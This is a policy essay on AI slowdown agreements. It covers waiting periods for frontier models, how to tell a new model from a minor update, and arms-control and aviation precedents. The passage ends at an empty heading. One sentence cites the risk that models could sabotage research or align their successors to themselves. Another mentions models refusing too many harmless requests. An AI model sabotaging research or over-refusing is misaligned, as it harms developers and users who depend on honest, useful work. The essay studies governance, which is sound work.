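A California bill introduced on 8 December 2026, SB 27, would start a set waiting period when the developer last changed a model's weights. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) explains that during that period the developer could still train and evaluate the model, serve it to customers and use it for safety and security work, but could not use it to automate frontier AI research. The rule would apply to developers that had spent more than $1 billion on such research in the past year and had trained at least one model with more than 10^25 FLOP. Lifland and colleagues support the bill and advised one of its co-sponsors.

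SB 27 largely avoids the problem of minor updates. Every change to the weights, however small, starts a new wait, but the developer can give customers the updated model straight away while its own researchers keep using the old one. Triggering the wait for a minor update is therefore much less disruptive than it would be under a rule that counts public releases.

In August, the AI Futures Project suggested a much longer delay. Companies could use a model for AI research only after at least nine months had passed since it finished training. The public would then often get a model before the developer's own researchers did, which the group thinks would help society respond. The rule would also delay the point at which models could sabotage research or align their successors to themselves. The group points out that sceptics of runaway self-improvement might accept the rule, since they would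 expect it to do little harm.

*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) mentions basing such a lag on capability, so that researchers could use only models no more capable than those the company had trained a given number of months earlier. It also describes a "freeze", which bars researchers from using any model above a fixed capability level. A lag based on age needs no capability test, but if fine-tuning counts as training, it treats an old model that the developer fine-tuned last week as new. A lag based on capability would let researchers use the fine-tuned model at once, provided somebody had tested it and found it within the limit.

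All these rules require someone to decide whether a model is doing AI research. Fixing a bug in a training program clearly counts, but fixing one in general software that the training team also uses is less clear. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could learn to make these judgements, though they would need to see what the models were doing inside the company.

### Starting the wait with training, or dropping the wait

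The parties could instead restrict training. *The scramble getting in position to pace the frontier* sketches an interim deal with China that might delay new training at data centres above a certain size. Large training runs are harder to hide than internal use, but the parties would have to act before anyone knew how capable a model would be. They would also miss capability gains from further reinforcement learning on an old base model.

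Amodei's outline also uses the start of training, but to trigger safety work. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training or internally deploying a new frontier model, and the government could block either step. Johnson reports that Amodei prefers this to limits on research compute because it rewards companies for building safer systems. Lifland would rather cap research compute.

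The AI Futures Project's version of a cap would require companies to spend, for example, at least 70% of their compute on serving customers and 25% on safety research whose code and results they publish, leaving at most 5% for improving capabilities. Larsen and Dean propose a looser cap of 15% from January 2027 and roughly estimate that it would delay the "intelligence explosion", a period of very rapid AI-driven progress, by a year.

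A compute cap needs no definition of a new model, because it works continuously and doesn't count releases. Developers could release a flagship model every week if they had one. Disputes would instead be over what counts as capabilities research. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), the fuller version of the same proposal, devotes a supplement to that question. The AI Futures Project also admits that a cap set at a constant percentage gains most of its extra time while models are still fairly weak, when the group thinks time is worth less.

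| Proposal | What starts the wait | What makes a model "new" | Who has to wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| NelsonDP's schedule | First public deployment | It exceeds a threshold and isn't a minor update | Customers |
| Amodei's outline | A new frontier model | "Significantly greater capabilities", with no figure | Capabilities researchers |
| Anthropic's trial | End of training | It "advances the frontier", as Anthropic judges | Capabilities researchers |
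| annawang's proposal | Filing a hash with an auditor | New weights, in a family substantially more capable than the last to wait | All staff except safety testers |
| AI Futures Project's lag | End of training | No test needed, since only age matters | Anyone using AI for AI research |
| SB 27's lag | Last change to the weights | Any change | Frontier AI researchers |
| Compute cap | Nothing | No test needed | Nobody, but research gets less compute |

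### Why a six-week delay may gain two or three days

Anthropic has also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) points out that the delay leaves its current models on sale. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland reports that the AI Futures Project's model estimates a median delay of only two to three days in dangerous capabilities, which the group thinks is slightly too low.

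Lifland's explanation is that research and development continue during the delay. Anthropic's staff can still run experiments, improve their methods and use existing models to help. When pretraining starts in January, they can use what they have learned, so the company recovers most of the lost time. Amodei could still be right that six weeks is a real commercial sacrifice, because a late product can lose customers even if research has hardly slowed.

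The estimate covers only the postponed training run. Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical staff from its capabilities teams to safety-related work, which could separately slow research. The company also used the delay to find and fix security problems, a benefit that an estimate of arrival dates doesn't include.

Gould and Bostock (2026) also found, in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, that the same model gives larger delays for rules on internal use. "ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence.

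| Measure | Delay to an AI that can fully automate AI research | Delay to an AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait before research use | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60-day wait | About 2 months for 60 to 90 days | About 3.5 to 5 months for 60 to 90 days | 126 days |

The first two columns of delays are Lifland's medians, and the last is Gould and Bostock's. Lifland assumes that developers apply the wait to every incremental improvement, which probably explains much of the contrast with Anthropic's single postponement. But even these waits would fall well short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped pacing might give. Gould and Bostock say this is because researchers carry on with the best model already available to them, which is only slightly behind the new one.

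These figures all come from one forecasting model, so their agreement isn't independent evidence. None of them covers a minimum interval between public releases. Still, the reasoning behind them suggests that such an interval would slow research less than an equally long wait before internal use, because researchers could keep using the newest model. Any slowdown would be indirect, through lost revenue, less competitive pressure or less distillation.

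### Testing whether release dates affect research

Anthropic's release pause looks like a natural experiment. If release dates matter to research, its unreleased models should improve more slowly during the pause than before it, and more slowly than those of competitors that keep releasing. Outsiders would need dated scores for internal models to check this, because scores for released models would show a gap whether or not research had slowed.

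Anthropic introduced the pause at about the same time as the training delay, the staff transfers and the 14-day trial, so nobody could easily tell which of them had caused a slowdown. The effect of one pause may also be too small to detect, even if it halves the pace of progress. At 29 index points a year, a developer gains about 6.7 points in 12 weeks. Halving that pace would reduce the gain by 3.3 points, barely more than the 2.8-point standard error of a measured gain in the earlier example.

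Auditors might learn more from compute records. If a company held back a release and then moved chips from serving customers to capabilities research, that would support the worry that a release rule speeds up research. If research spending fell along with revenue, the rule would be slowing research, though perhaps only at companies that depend on sales to pay for training.

Evidence about how quickly rivals catch up would also help. Competitors couldn't openly query Mythos Preview between April and June, but they could query Fable 5 afterwards. If they caught up faster once a model of that class was on general sale, delaying releases would seem to slow at least the followers. Separating this effect from the normal pace of their own work would take several such cases.

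The most direct way to test how much internal use speeds up research would be for a developer to run an experiment on its own teams. For the first 14 days after training a model, it could give the model to a randomly chosen half of its research teams while the others kept using the previous one. If the teams with the new model got much more done, a rule that didn't cover internal use would miss an important cause of fast progress. A small difference would suggest that short waits before internal use achieve little too, and would strengthen the case for longer waits or a cap on research compute.

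## Where a minor update ends and a new model begins

After the parties choose the event that starts a waiting period, they still have to decide which changes make a model a new one. NelsonDP's *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?* excludes patches and minor product updates but doesn't explain how to recognize them. This omission matters most when a developer keeps improving a released model for months, because the developer could deliver most of a new flagship's gains as updates.

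### What developers change after a release

Some changes don't alter the model's weights. A developer can cut the price, add a filter that blocks dangerous requests, or rewrite the system prompt, which is the set of instructions the model receives before each conversation. It can also give the model new tools, such as a web browser, or better agent software, which lets the model carry out long tasks in many steps. Other changes produce new weights, and they range from a small retraining that corrects one fault to the training of a new base model.

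| Change | New weights? | Can it raise measured ability? |
|---|---|---|
| Price cut | No | Not on a test with a fixed setup |
| Faster service | Sometimes, if the developer stores the weights less precisely | Seldom, and it may lower ability slightly |
| New system prompt | No | Usually a little at most |
| Security patch to filters or other software | No | Only if it loosens a restriction |
| New tools or agent software | No | Yes, sometimes a lot |
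| Longer context (the text a model can take in at once) | Often | Yes, on long tasks |
| Retraining to fix a fault | Yes | Usually a little at most |
| Further fine-tuning or reinforcement learning | Yes | Anything from no gain to a very large one |
| Distilled smaller model | Yes | Seldom above its teacher, but possibly above anything yet released |
| New base model | Yes | Usually |

Few people have measured each kind of change separately, but the earlier scores on Anthropic's in-house capability index give an idea of the range. Between models with about the same pretraining loss, gains ran from three points (Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.6 Sonnet) to 22 points (GPT-4o to o3). GPT-4.5, which had a better base model, scored only ten points above GPT-4o.

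New software can also make a product much stronger without changing the model's weights. GPT-6.2 Astra reached its perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 only with software adapted for OpenAI's models, and a developer could ship such software a month after the model.

Even a price cut can increase what customers can do with a model. Suppose a model solves a programming problem on 20% of independent attempts, and a program can check the answers. A customer who can afford five attempts has a 67% chance of getting a solution. If the price halves, the same money buys ten attempts, and the chance rises to 89%. Hardly anyone would call the cheaper service a new model, though, and its score would stay the same on a test that fixes the number of attempts.

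A model's name is the simplest sign of a major change. When Epoch AI studied whether progress had sped up, one of its four ways of selecting data used only the mainline numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, leaving out minor variants. Its main conclusions held under all four. Names are good enough for studying a trend, but developers choose them, and a slowdown agreement would give developers a good reason to release a strong new model under an old name.

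### The EU's one-third rule

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a numerical threshold for when a modified model counts as new, but only for companies that modify someone else's model. Such a company becomes the provider of a new model if its changes significantly alter the original's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats the use of more than a third of the original training compute as an indication of such a change.

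In the earlier example of a model trained with 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, a third of the training compute is 6 × 10^24 FLOP. If the model has 200 billion active parameters, a company could train it on another 5 trillion tokens before reaching that limit. This would take 10,000 H100 chips about 18 days at 40% of their peak speed. The European Commission expects most fine-tuning to stay below the limit.

The Commission chose a fraction of the original training compute because the same extra data takes more compute on a larger model. Training on five trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^24 FLOP on the example model, but a tenth of that on a model with 20 billion active parameters. A company that can't find out or estimate the original compute uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. For a model with systemic risk, that is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, little more than half the limit that applies to the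 example model when its original compute is known.

The one-third figure is only an indicator, and the standard is still "significant change". *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) points out that this standard is not very specific and depends on the facts of each case.

The guidelines apply a different rule when a provider trains its own model further. A model's lifecycle begins with its large pretraining run, and everything the same provider does downstream of that run counts as part of the same model, whether before or after it goes on sale. The Commission adopted this broad meaning because distillation, merging and similar techniques make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins. If an outside company spends 7 × 10^24 FLOP on improving the example model, the result will probably be a new model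 for legal purposes, whereas the same work by the original developer does not create a new one.

This makes sense for the AI Act. The original developer already has to keep its documentation current and assess the model's risks throughout the lifecycle, so those duties still apply when it improves the model. The one-third rule is meant to give duties to a newcomer whose changes the original developer couldn't have foreseen.

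The lifecycle definition would not work in a slowdown agreement. NelsonDP counts the "first public deployment of a model", and under the lifecycle definition every version from one pretraining run would share a single first deployment. If o3 came from the same run as GPT-4o, as their losses suggest, it would have been a minor update despite its 22-point gain. The wording might even treat a second round of training larger than the first as a minor update, if it continued from the original weights.

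The parties could instead apply the one-third rule to developers' own updates. That would catch heavy retraining but miss new tools and gains from reinforcement learning that uses little compute. It would also need a clear baseline. If a developer could compare each update with the latest version, three updates of just under a third each would raise the example model's total from 1.8 × 10^25 to nearly 4.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and none would count as a frontier release.

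### Updates under the EU code and California's law

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out a voluntary way for developers to meet the AI Act's safety duties. A company that signs the code writes a Model Report explaining why its model's risks are acceptable. It must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to think that something has "materially undermined" this explanation. The examples include a material change in capabilities through further post-training, additional tools or more computation when the model runs. The code therefore covers improvements that don't change the weights, which the one-third rule misses.

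Before a developer puts a deliberate change to a model on the market, it must finish the new report and a full risk assessment, though it can reuse any earlier work that still applies. It also updates the report for its most capable models at least every six months. It can skip an update if, for example, nothing relevant has changed or it will release a more capable model within a month.

Samwald and colleagues give no figure for "materially". A cautious developer that reads the word too broadly under a safety code does some unnecessary testing, but the same caution under a slowdown agreement could delay it by 24 weeks. It would therefore probably interpret the word much more narrowly in a slowdown agreement.

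California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers to publish a transparency report when they deploy a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". The law doesn't define the phrase. Instead, it requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to explain in a published safety framework how they determine when a model is "substantially modified enough" to need a report.

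The developer must then follow its framework, and the law forbids materially false or misleading statements about whether it has. The developer can still rewrite the test, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Smaller frontier developers must also report on substantially modified models, but they don't have to write a test.

According to the National Law Review, a state agency reviews the law's definitions every year and may recommend updates, so it could suggest a common standard. Anthropic used the same undefined phrase in its proposal for transparency rules, which would have companies update their published safety information "if models are substantially modified".

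California's requirement that developers publish their test in advance is worth copying, because it prevents them from inventing a convenient one after seeing a model's scores. But if rival developers each wrote their own definition of a frontier release, the one with the loosest test would wait least often, and the others would soon want to loosen theirs.

### When companies test a model again

The companies' first safety policies based the timing of new tests on effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better methods. If a new algorithm halves the operations needed for a given result, each operation counts double. In 2023 and 2024, Anthropic planned to test for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, OpenAI after every twofold increase and Google DeepMind after every sixfold increase. Google DeepMind also aimed to test after every three months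 of fine-tuning progress.

Later versions of Anthropic's policy, including the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), kept the fourfold test, which compared each model with the last one that had been fully assessed. They also required a full assessment once six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated, because Anthropic had no good way to measure how much these added.

The fourfold test would apply at intervals that suit a slowdown agreement fairly well. In an example from a footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple, so effective compute grows ninefold. If this took a year, a developer would reach a fourfold increase about every seven and a half months. If progress then doubled in speed, the interval would shrink to just under four months.

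Anthropic replaced this system in February 2026. It now publishes a Risk Report covering all its publicly deployed models every three to six months, regardless of when it releases new ones. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model it considers "significantly more capable" than every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed publicly. The relevant risks are chemical and biological weapons, dangerous behaviour by the AI itself, and automated research. The policy sets no numerical threshold for "significantly".

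The new baseline would also be risky in a slowdown agreement. Anthropic accepts a system card as a public analysis, so if it published one with every update, the baseline would rise every time. A series of modest updates might then never include one that was significantly more capable than the one before. This hardly matters for transparency, since the public would have an analysis of each version, but a minimum interval based on the same comparison would never start.

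OpenAI's current approach resembles the EU code. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI has to revise a model's safety report if post-training changes the model's capabilities or new integrations increase the risk. At least every six months, the company also checks whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* focuses on severe harm, such as an incident causing more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. An update that greatly improved a model's translations might therefore matter little under this framework but a lot in an agreement about the pace of progress.

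| Rule | What calls for a new report or new duties | What the developer compares the model with |
|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines, changes by another company | Significant change, indicated by more than a third of the original compute | The original model |
| EU guidelines, provider's own changes | No new model, but existing duties continue | No comparison needed |
| EU code of practice | Material change in capabilities, tools or use | The case made in the current Model Report |
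| California's SB 53 | "Substantially modified" version | The existing model |
| Anthropic until early 2026 | Fourfold effective compute, or six months of fine-tuning | The last model to have a full assessment |
| Anthropic since February 2026 | "Significantly more capable" model | All models with a public risk analysis |
| OpenAI | Changed capabilities after post-training, or riskier integrations | The current report |

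### Three updates of four points

Suppose an agreement defines a frontier release as one that gains at least five points on a capability index. A developer makes a frontier release that scores 170, followed by three updates that each add four points. Whether any of the updates counts as a frontier release depends on whether the agreement compares each one with the release just before it or with the one that scored 170.

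| Release | Score | Gain over the previous version | Gain over the last frontier release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier release | 170 | Starting point | Starting point |
| First update | 174 | 4, does not count | 4, does not count |
| Second update | 178 | 4, does not count | 8, counts |
| Third update | 182 | 4, does not count | 4 above the new baseline of 178, does not count |

If the developer compares each update only with the previous version, it can keep releasing small updates indefinitely. At the earlier examples' pace of 29 points a year, a four-point update would be ready about every seven weeks. After a year, the public would have a model 29 points better, though no update would have counted as a frontier release.

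If the baseline is the last frontier release, the second update counts as a frontier release. It would be ready about 14 weeks after the last one, so a 12-week interval wouldn't delay it, but a 24-week interval would make the developer hold it for another ten weeks. The developer could also trim the second update to stay just under five points above the baseline and save the remaining improvement for its next frontier release. That would be a good outcome for the agreement, since the developer's best public model would improve by less than five points during the wait.

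An error in the baseline's score lasts longer when the baseline is fixed. Suppose each score has a standard error of two points, and testers scored the last frontier release two points too low. Every later patch then appears two points better than it is. A patch that adds nothing has about a 7% chance of counting as a frontier release. If the developer ships 20 such patches before its next frontier release, it should expect at least one false alarm. Retesting the old model alongside each doubtful update would correct this, if the developer keeps the old weights.

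A developer could also submit several versions of an update in the hope that one passes as minor. With the same errors, an update with a true gain of seven points has a 24% chance of appearing to gain less than five. If the developer submits three slightly different versions, the chance that at least one passes as minor rises to about 45%. The parties could prevent this by averaging the scores of all submitted versions, or by limiting how often a developer may submit one.

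### Budgets, lists and the burden of proof

A cumulative budget would cap the total training compute a developer could use for updates between two frontier releases, which would limit splitting without relying on test scores. A budget of one per cent of the example model's compute, or 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP, would allow 18 repairs of the size considered earlier (10^22 FLOP each). A budget of one third would allow 600.

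The developer would always know how much of its budget remained, and would use no less of it by dividing the training into smaller pieces. But the budget is a poor measure of improvement, because a small amount of reinforcement learning can add more ability than a large amount of routine maintenance, and new agent software may add ability without any training. Safety training would also use up the budget, so a developer might skimp on it. It seems better to treat an exhausted budget as a reason to test the model than as proof of a frontier release. Anthropic's old six-month rule worked similarly, but used time instead of compute.

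The parties could also write a closed list of exempt changes, such as price cuts, faster service with the same weights, and filters that only block more requests. Nobody would have to test these changes, and developers could use the list to plan their updates. The list would have to describe changes by what the developer does to the model, since a label such as "bug fix" or "performance improvement" could cover almost anything. A change would also need to lose its exemption if the developer shipped it with one that wasn't on the list. Otherwise, a developer could include a month of reinforcement learning in a release described as a patch.

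For changes outside the list, the agreement could presume that a release counts unless the developer shows that it is minor. The developer is best placed to provide evidence because it has the training records and usually knows what it set out to improve. The European Commission already does something similar when a developer argues that a model above the EU's compute threshold isn't among the most advanced. The developer must supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. If the Commission accepts the argument, the developer must notify it again when the facts change substantially.

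Such a presumption would be harsh if the tests were noisy. Suppose the developer has to show with 95% confidence that an update gains less than five points. With a standard error of two points on each score, the measured gain would have to be below about 0.3 points. A patch that adds nothing would fail that standard about 45% of the time and have to wait. With a standard error of 0.75 points on each score, the measured gain could be as high as 3.3 points, and almost every such patch would pass.

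The fixed baseline is the most important of these remedies, because without it developers could get around any measure of size by splitting a large update into smaller ones. A closed list would settle most routine cases, and the presumption could apply to the rest once the tests were precise enough. Until then, the parties might let developers use other evidence to prove that an update is minor, such as a record of a small retraining on a narrow set of examples.

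The parties could also ask developers to declare their plans. Under the EU code, a Model Report already describes the techniques a company intends to use on the model over the next six months and how future versions may differ. A tester who knew that a developer had planned a major round of reinforcement learning would have reason to look closely at the next update, even if the developer called it a patch. The code also requires each updated report to contain a changelog with a version number, a date and the reasons for the update. This would help testers add up successive changes.

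### Letting security fixes through

All these remedies could delay urgent fixes. Under the EU code, a developer must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model within five days, and a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. An agreement would be hard to defend if it made developers report a flaw within days and then wait weeks to release the fix.

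The easiest fixes to exempt are those that only restrict what users can do. A developer can block a type of request, disable a dangerous tool or withdraw the model without making anyone's AI more capable. Loosening a restriction, however, can give users more capable AI. If Anthropic relaxed the safeguards that sent some of Claude Fable 5's requests to a weaker model, customers would get stronger answers to those requests even though the weights hadn't changed. Under the code by Samwald and colleagues, weaker safeguards can be a reason for a company to reassess its whole safety framework. A slowdown agreement should likewise require a model to be tested again when its developer removes protections.

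Exempting only filters would disadvantage developers that publish their weights. They can't add a filter to copies that other people run, so they have to repair the model by publishing new weights. Other developers also sometimes need to retrain, when users keep finding ways around the filters.

For these cases, the agreement could let the developer release the fix at once and have testers examine it afterwards. In the earlier example, a developer that finds a flaw in week three of a ten-week interval would release the repaired model immediately. If the testers find no significant gain, the next frontier release can still come in week ten.

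If they find a gain of five points or more, the repaired model counts as a frontier release. The developer must then wait out the seven weeks it skipped plus the next twelve-week interval, so its next frontier release can't come before week 22, the same as if it had held the repaired model until week ten. Users still get the repair in week three, and the developer gains little from disguising an upgrade as a fix. It would still have the stronger model on sale seven weeks early, so the parties might add a penalty for deliberate abuse.

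Testers could also mistake an honest repair for a gain in capability. If a model refuses too many harmless requests, fixing that fault may raise its score by several points, even though it could have done the work all along. Before deciding whether the update counts as a new model, testers could run the old model with a setup that gets around the unnecessary refusals and see how much of the gain remains.

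### Models that change every week

The hardest case for any rule about releases is a model that its developer updates continuously. The developer might retrain the model a little every week, using recent conversations and new tasks, and move customers to the latest version without an announcement. At 29 points a year, the model would gain a bit over half a point a week, and no single update would look like a new model.

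This causes little trouble under the EU guidelines, because the developer has one model with continuing duties and nobody needs to identify the week when it became a new one. A minimum interval between frontier releases, however, requires a date for each release. With a fixed baseline, that date is the day the model reaches five points above the last frontier release, which takes about nine weeks at this pace. The developer would then have to stop improving the public version for three weeks under a 12-week interval, or 15 weeks under a 24-week one.

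Testers would have to choose how often to measure the model. The EU code normally allows up to six months between updates to the report on a developer's most capable models, but that would be far too long here, since the model would gain more than 14 points in that time. Monthly tests would catch the change sooner but would give more false alarms. After four weeks, the model's true gain would be 2.2 points, but with the usual two-point errors there would be a 16% chance of measuring a gain of five points or more. A second test before any ruling would prevent some of these false alarms.

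The developer could simplify this by updating the public model only on fixed dates, perhaps once a month, and keeping a copy of each version. It could file a hash of every copy with an auditor, as annawang proposes for internal models, so that it couldn't later substitute a weaker one. The code of practice also allows quick automated tests at agreed points, defined by time, training compute or the compute the model uses when it runs. Testers could run these on every monthly version and save slower tests for versions that came close to the limit.

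With fixed dates, developers would lose some of the benefit of continuous learning, such as keeping a model current with the news. They could recover much of it by letting the model search for recent information without changing its weights. But search would be a new tool, and if it greatly improved the model's work, it would need the same tests as any other update.

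## How arms treaties and product regulators separate new designs from modified ones

NelsonDP's schedule borrows from nuclear arms control, where American and Soviet negotiators spent years trying to define what counted as a new missile. Aviation and medical regulators face a similar problem whenever a company changes an aircraft or device they have already approved.

### One new missile each

In June 1979 Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II, a treaty that capped the number of long-range nuclear weapons and was meant to slow their improvement. Each side could test and deploy only one new type of intercontinental ballistic missile, and it had to be a light one. A type counted as new if nobody had flight-tested it by 1 May 1979.

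Both sides could still modernize their old missiles, so the treaty had to define "new". A missile was new if it had a different number of stages from the existing types, or if any stage used a different type of propellant (liquid or solid). It was also new if its length, largest diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight differed by more than 5%. Throw-weight is the weight of the warheads in their protective shells, the devices that aim and release them, and any decoys.

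The permitted new missile was likely to change during testing, so the treaty set its baseline late. The baseline was the missile's four measurements at its 25th launch, or at the last launch before deployment if that came first. After that, each measurement had to stay within 5% of its baseline value. Over the last twelve launches up to that point, no measurement could vary by more than 10% from one launch to another, which prevented a side from testing very different designs and choosing the baseline afterwards.

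The Federation of American Scientists, a group that studies nuclear weapons policy, described in its March 1984 newsletter how the negotiators arrived at 5%. The Carter administration first tried to ban all modifications, including better guidance systems, but gave up after opposition from both sides. The Pentagon was planning improvements, and smaller changes would have been hard to detect through aerial photography and remote monitoring. The figure therefore reflected what each side could measure rather than how much change would be dangerous.

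One official told the Federation that the Soviets would be able to "make endless, elegant modifications within a strict set of parameters". The criteria did not include accuracy, so a missile could become much more accurate without counting as a new type. A compute threshold has a similar weakness when developers find better training methods.

### The dispute over the SS-25

In October 1982 the Soviet Union began testing a ten-warhead missile, the SS-24, and declared it the one new type it was allowed. In February 1983 it tested a smaller, single-warhead missile, the SS-25. The Soviet Union called this a modernized SS-13, a missile first tested in 1965, but the United States called it a second new type.

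Both missiles had three stages and used solid fuel, so those tests didn't settle the matter. In a State Department memo, *The SS–X–24 and SS–X–25*, Timbie (1985) wrote that the American objection was based on throw-weight. By 1986 the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency estimated that the SS-25's throw-weight was 50% greater than the SS-13's, according to the Washington Post's *Two Sticking Points of SALT* (1986). Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the Soviet chief of staff, replied that the Americans had underestimated the SS-13's throw-weight and overestimated the SS-25's.

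If American analysts had made two moderate errors, the SS-25 could have been a permitted modernization of the SS-13. Suppose they put the SS-13 at 100 units and the SS-25 at 150, but the true figures were 118 and 123. The difference would then be about 4%, which the treaty allowed.

The Soviets did not disclose the specifications, so the Americans had to estimate them by watching test flights and intercepting telemetry, the data a missile radios to the ground. The Federation reported that the Americans had never obtained complete data on the SS-13's launch-weight or throw-weight, because the Soviets had tested it when American surveillance was much less effective. In March 1983 Ronald Reagan said it was difficult to get "hard and fast evidence" of a violation. In February 1985, after two years of SS-25 tests, the White House's *Soviet Noncompliance with Arms Control Agreements* found the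 evidence convincing. However, those tests could improve the estimate for the SS-25 but not for the SS-13.

The two governments also disagreed about what the test flights had carried. SALT II required the warhead and its shell on this kind of missile to make up at least half of the throw-weight, so that nobody could quickly add more warheads. Early American estimates put the SS-25's share at 40% to 50%. In a second directive, in December 1985, the White House argued that the missile would break this rule even if it were a modernized SS-13. The Soviets said the share was above half, and implied that they had tested the missile with a lighter instrument package in place of the warhead. If so, the armed missile would have had a higher throw-weight than the tests showed, making it harder for the Soviets to claim that it was a modernized SS-13.

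### What the dispute procedure achieved

The Standing Consultative Commission, the two governments' permanent body for such disputes, had no power to overrule either of them. According to the CIA's *SCC-XXIX Decision Document* (1985), the Soviets told the commission that they had deployed 18 launchers for the missile and still maintained that it was not a new type. The American agencies agreed to repeat their finding at the next session and reserve the right to respond. Their delegates would say that the violation was irreversible, because the Soviets could not unlearn what they had learned from the tests, and would then drop the subject.

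The commission made little more progress on telemetry. SALT II banned encryption that impeded verification, and the Americans complained that the Soviets were encrypting SS-25 test data. The Soviets asked which channels the Americans needed, but the Americans would not say. An answer might have revealed what American intelligence could intercept. Testers of AI models may face a similar problem if they must justify a disputed score without revealing their private test questions.

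By June 1986 the US defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, had counted 72 deployed SS-25s. Reagan had just announced that the United States would exceed SALT II's numerical limits, citing Soviet noncompliance.

Politics may explain much of the failure. The US Senate never ratified SALT II, and Everard argues in *Arms Control Discourse* that the Reagan administration heavily downplayed the commission's role between 1981 and 1985. But even two cooperative governments would have struggled to apply a 5% limit without an agreed figure for the SS-13. The Federation thought the American negotiators should have specified which old missiles the Soviets could modernize. The negotiators had done something similar with the SS-16, which the treaty banned by name.

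The Federation also considered the SS-25 no threat to American security. A mobile missile with one warhead was harder to destroy and less suited to a first strike than the large multiple-warhead missiles it might replace, and American experts had recommended moving to such weapons. The rule was meant to restrain dangerous improvements, but the governments argued for more than three years about a missile that many specialists found reassuring.

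### START I

The negotiators of START I, which the two countries signed in July 1991, reconsidered the definition. Edward Rowny, a former American arms negotiator, recalls in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs* that the Soviets refused to take throw-weight into account, although he thought it was the best measure of a weapon's potential capability. The final definition, in the U.S. State Department's *Terms and Their Definitions*, includes throw-weight, but only in combination with a physical change to the missile.

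| Characteristic | New type under SALT II | New type under START I |
|---|---|---|
| Number of stages | Any difference | Any difference |
| Propellant of any stage | Different type | Different type |
| Launch-weight | More than 5% different | At least 10% different |
| Length | More than 5% different | At least 10% different, for the first stage or for the missile without its front section |
| Diameter | More than 5% different at the widest point | At least 5% different in the first stage |
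| Throw-weight | More than 5% different | At least 21% higher, with a change of at least 5% in the length of the first stage |

Under START I, a missile could carry 50% more than its predecessor and still count as the same type, as long as its first stage stayed nearly the same length and nothing else crossed a limit. Requiring a change in length as well made the rule easier to verify but weaker. The parties to a slowdown agreement would make a similar trade-off if they counted a large gain in capability only when the developer had also used much more training compute.

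START I dealt with the baseline problem more directly. Before signing, the two sides exchanged data that included the technical characteristics of their missiles, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Memorandum of Understanding*. They also agreed to baseline inspections to help verify it. The Soviet entries gave a throw-weight of 600 kilograms for the SS-13 and 1,000 for the SS-25, which is two-thirds more. The gap supports the American side of the old dispute, although START I had its own rules for measuring throw-weight.

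One of those rules prevented a country from testing a missile with a light load and adding weight later. Under the U.S. State Department's *Throw-Weight Protocol*, the highest throw-weight in a new intercontinental missile's flight tests had to at least equal the calculated maximum it could carry 11,000 kilometres. The first seven flights normally didn't count.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

An aircraft maker needs a type certificate for each design. If the maker changes a certified design, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires a new certificate only when the change is so extensive that the agency must re-examine substantially the whole design. Otherwise the maker can amend the existing certificate.

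Under the FAA's changed-product rule, a significant change to an aircraft generally has to meet current safety standards, but the parts it doesn't affect can stay under the older ones. A change is automatically significant if it alters the aircraft's general configuration or principles of construction, or invalidates the assumptions behind the original certification. The FAA also has to consider earlier design changes, so a maker can't avoid the rule simply by dividing a large redesign into small steps.

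The FAA first certified the 737 in 1967 and approved the first version of the 737 MAX in 2017 by amending the same certificate. The MAX had larger engines, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down and acted on readings from a single sensor. Faulty readings triggered MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

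The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of regulators, concluded in 2019 that the FAA had followed the changed-product rule when it certified the Boeing 737 MAX. The panel found that the process worked for separate changes but did not adequately address their cumulative effects, how systems interacted, or how pilots would respond. The 737 MAX crashes show the danger of reviewing changes one by one, but they don't prove that the FAA should have required a new certificate, because it could have missed the fault in a wholly new aircraft too.

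A developer could similarly add a tool in one month, better agent software in the next and a little reinforcement learning in the third. Each change might look minor alone, even if together they let the model do work it couldn't do before. Testers would have to compare the whole product, as customers use it, with what it was at the last frontier release.

Boeing also had a commercial reason to keep the MAX close to earlier 737s, because airlines wanted to avoid expensive simulator training for their pilots. Developers under a slowdown agreement would also have a reason to present a new model as an old one.

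### Medical software that changes after approval

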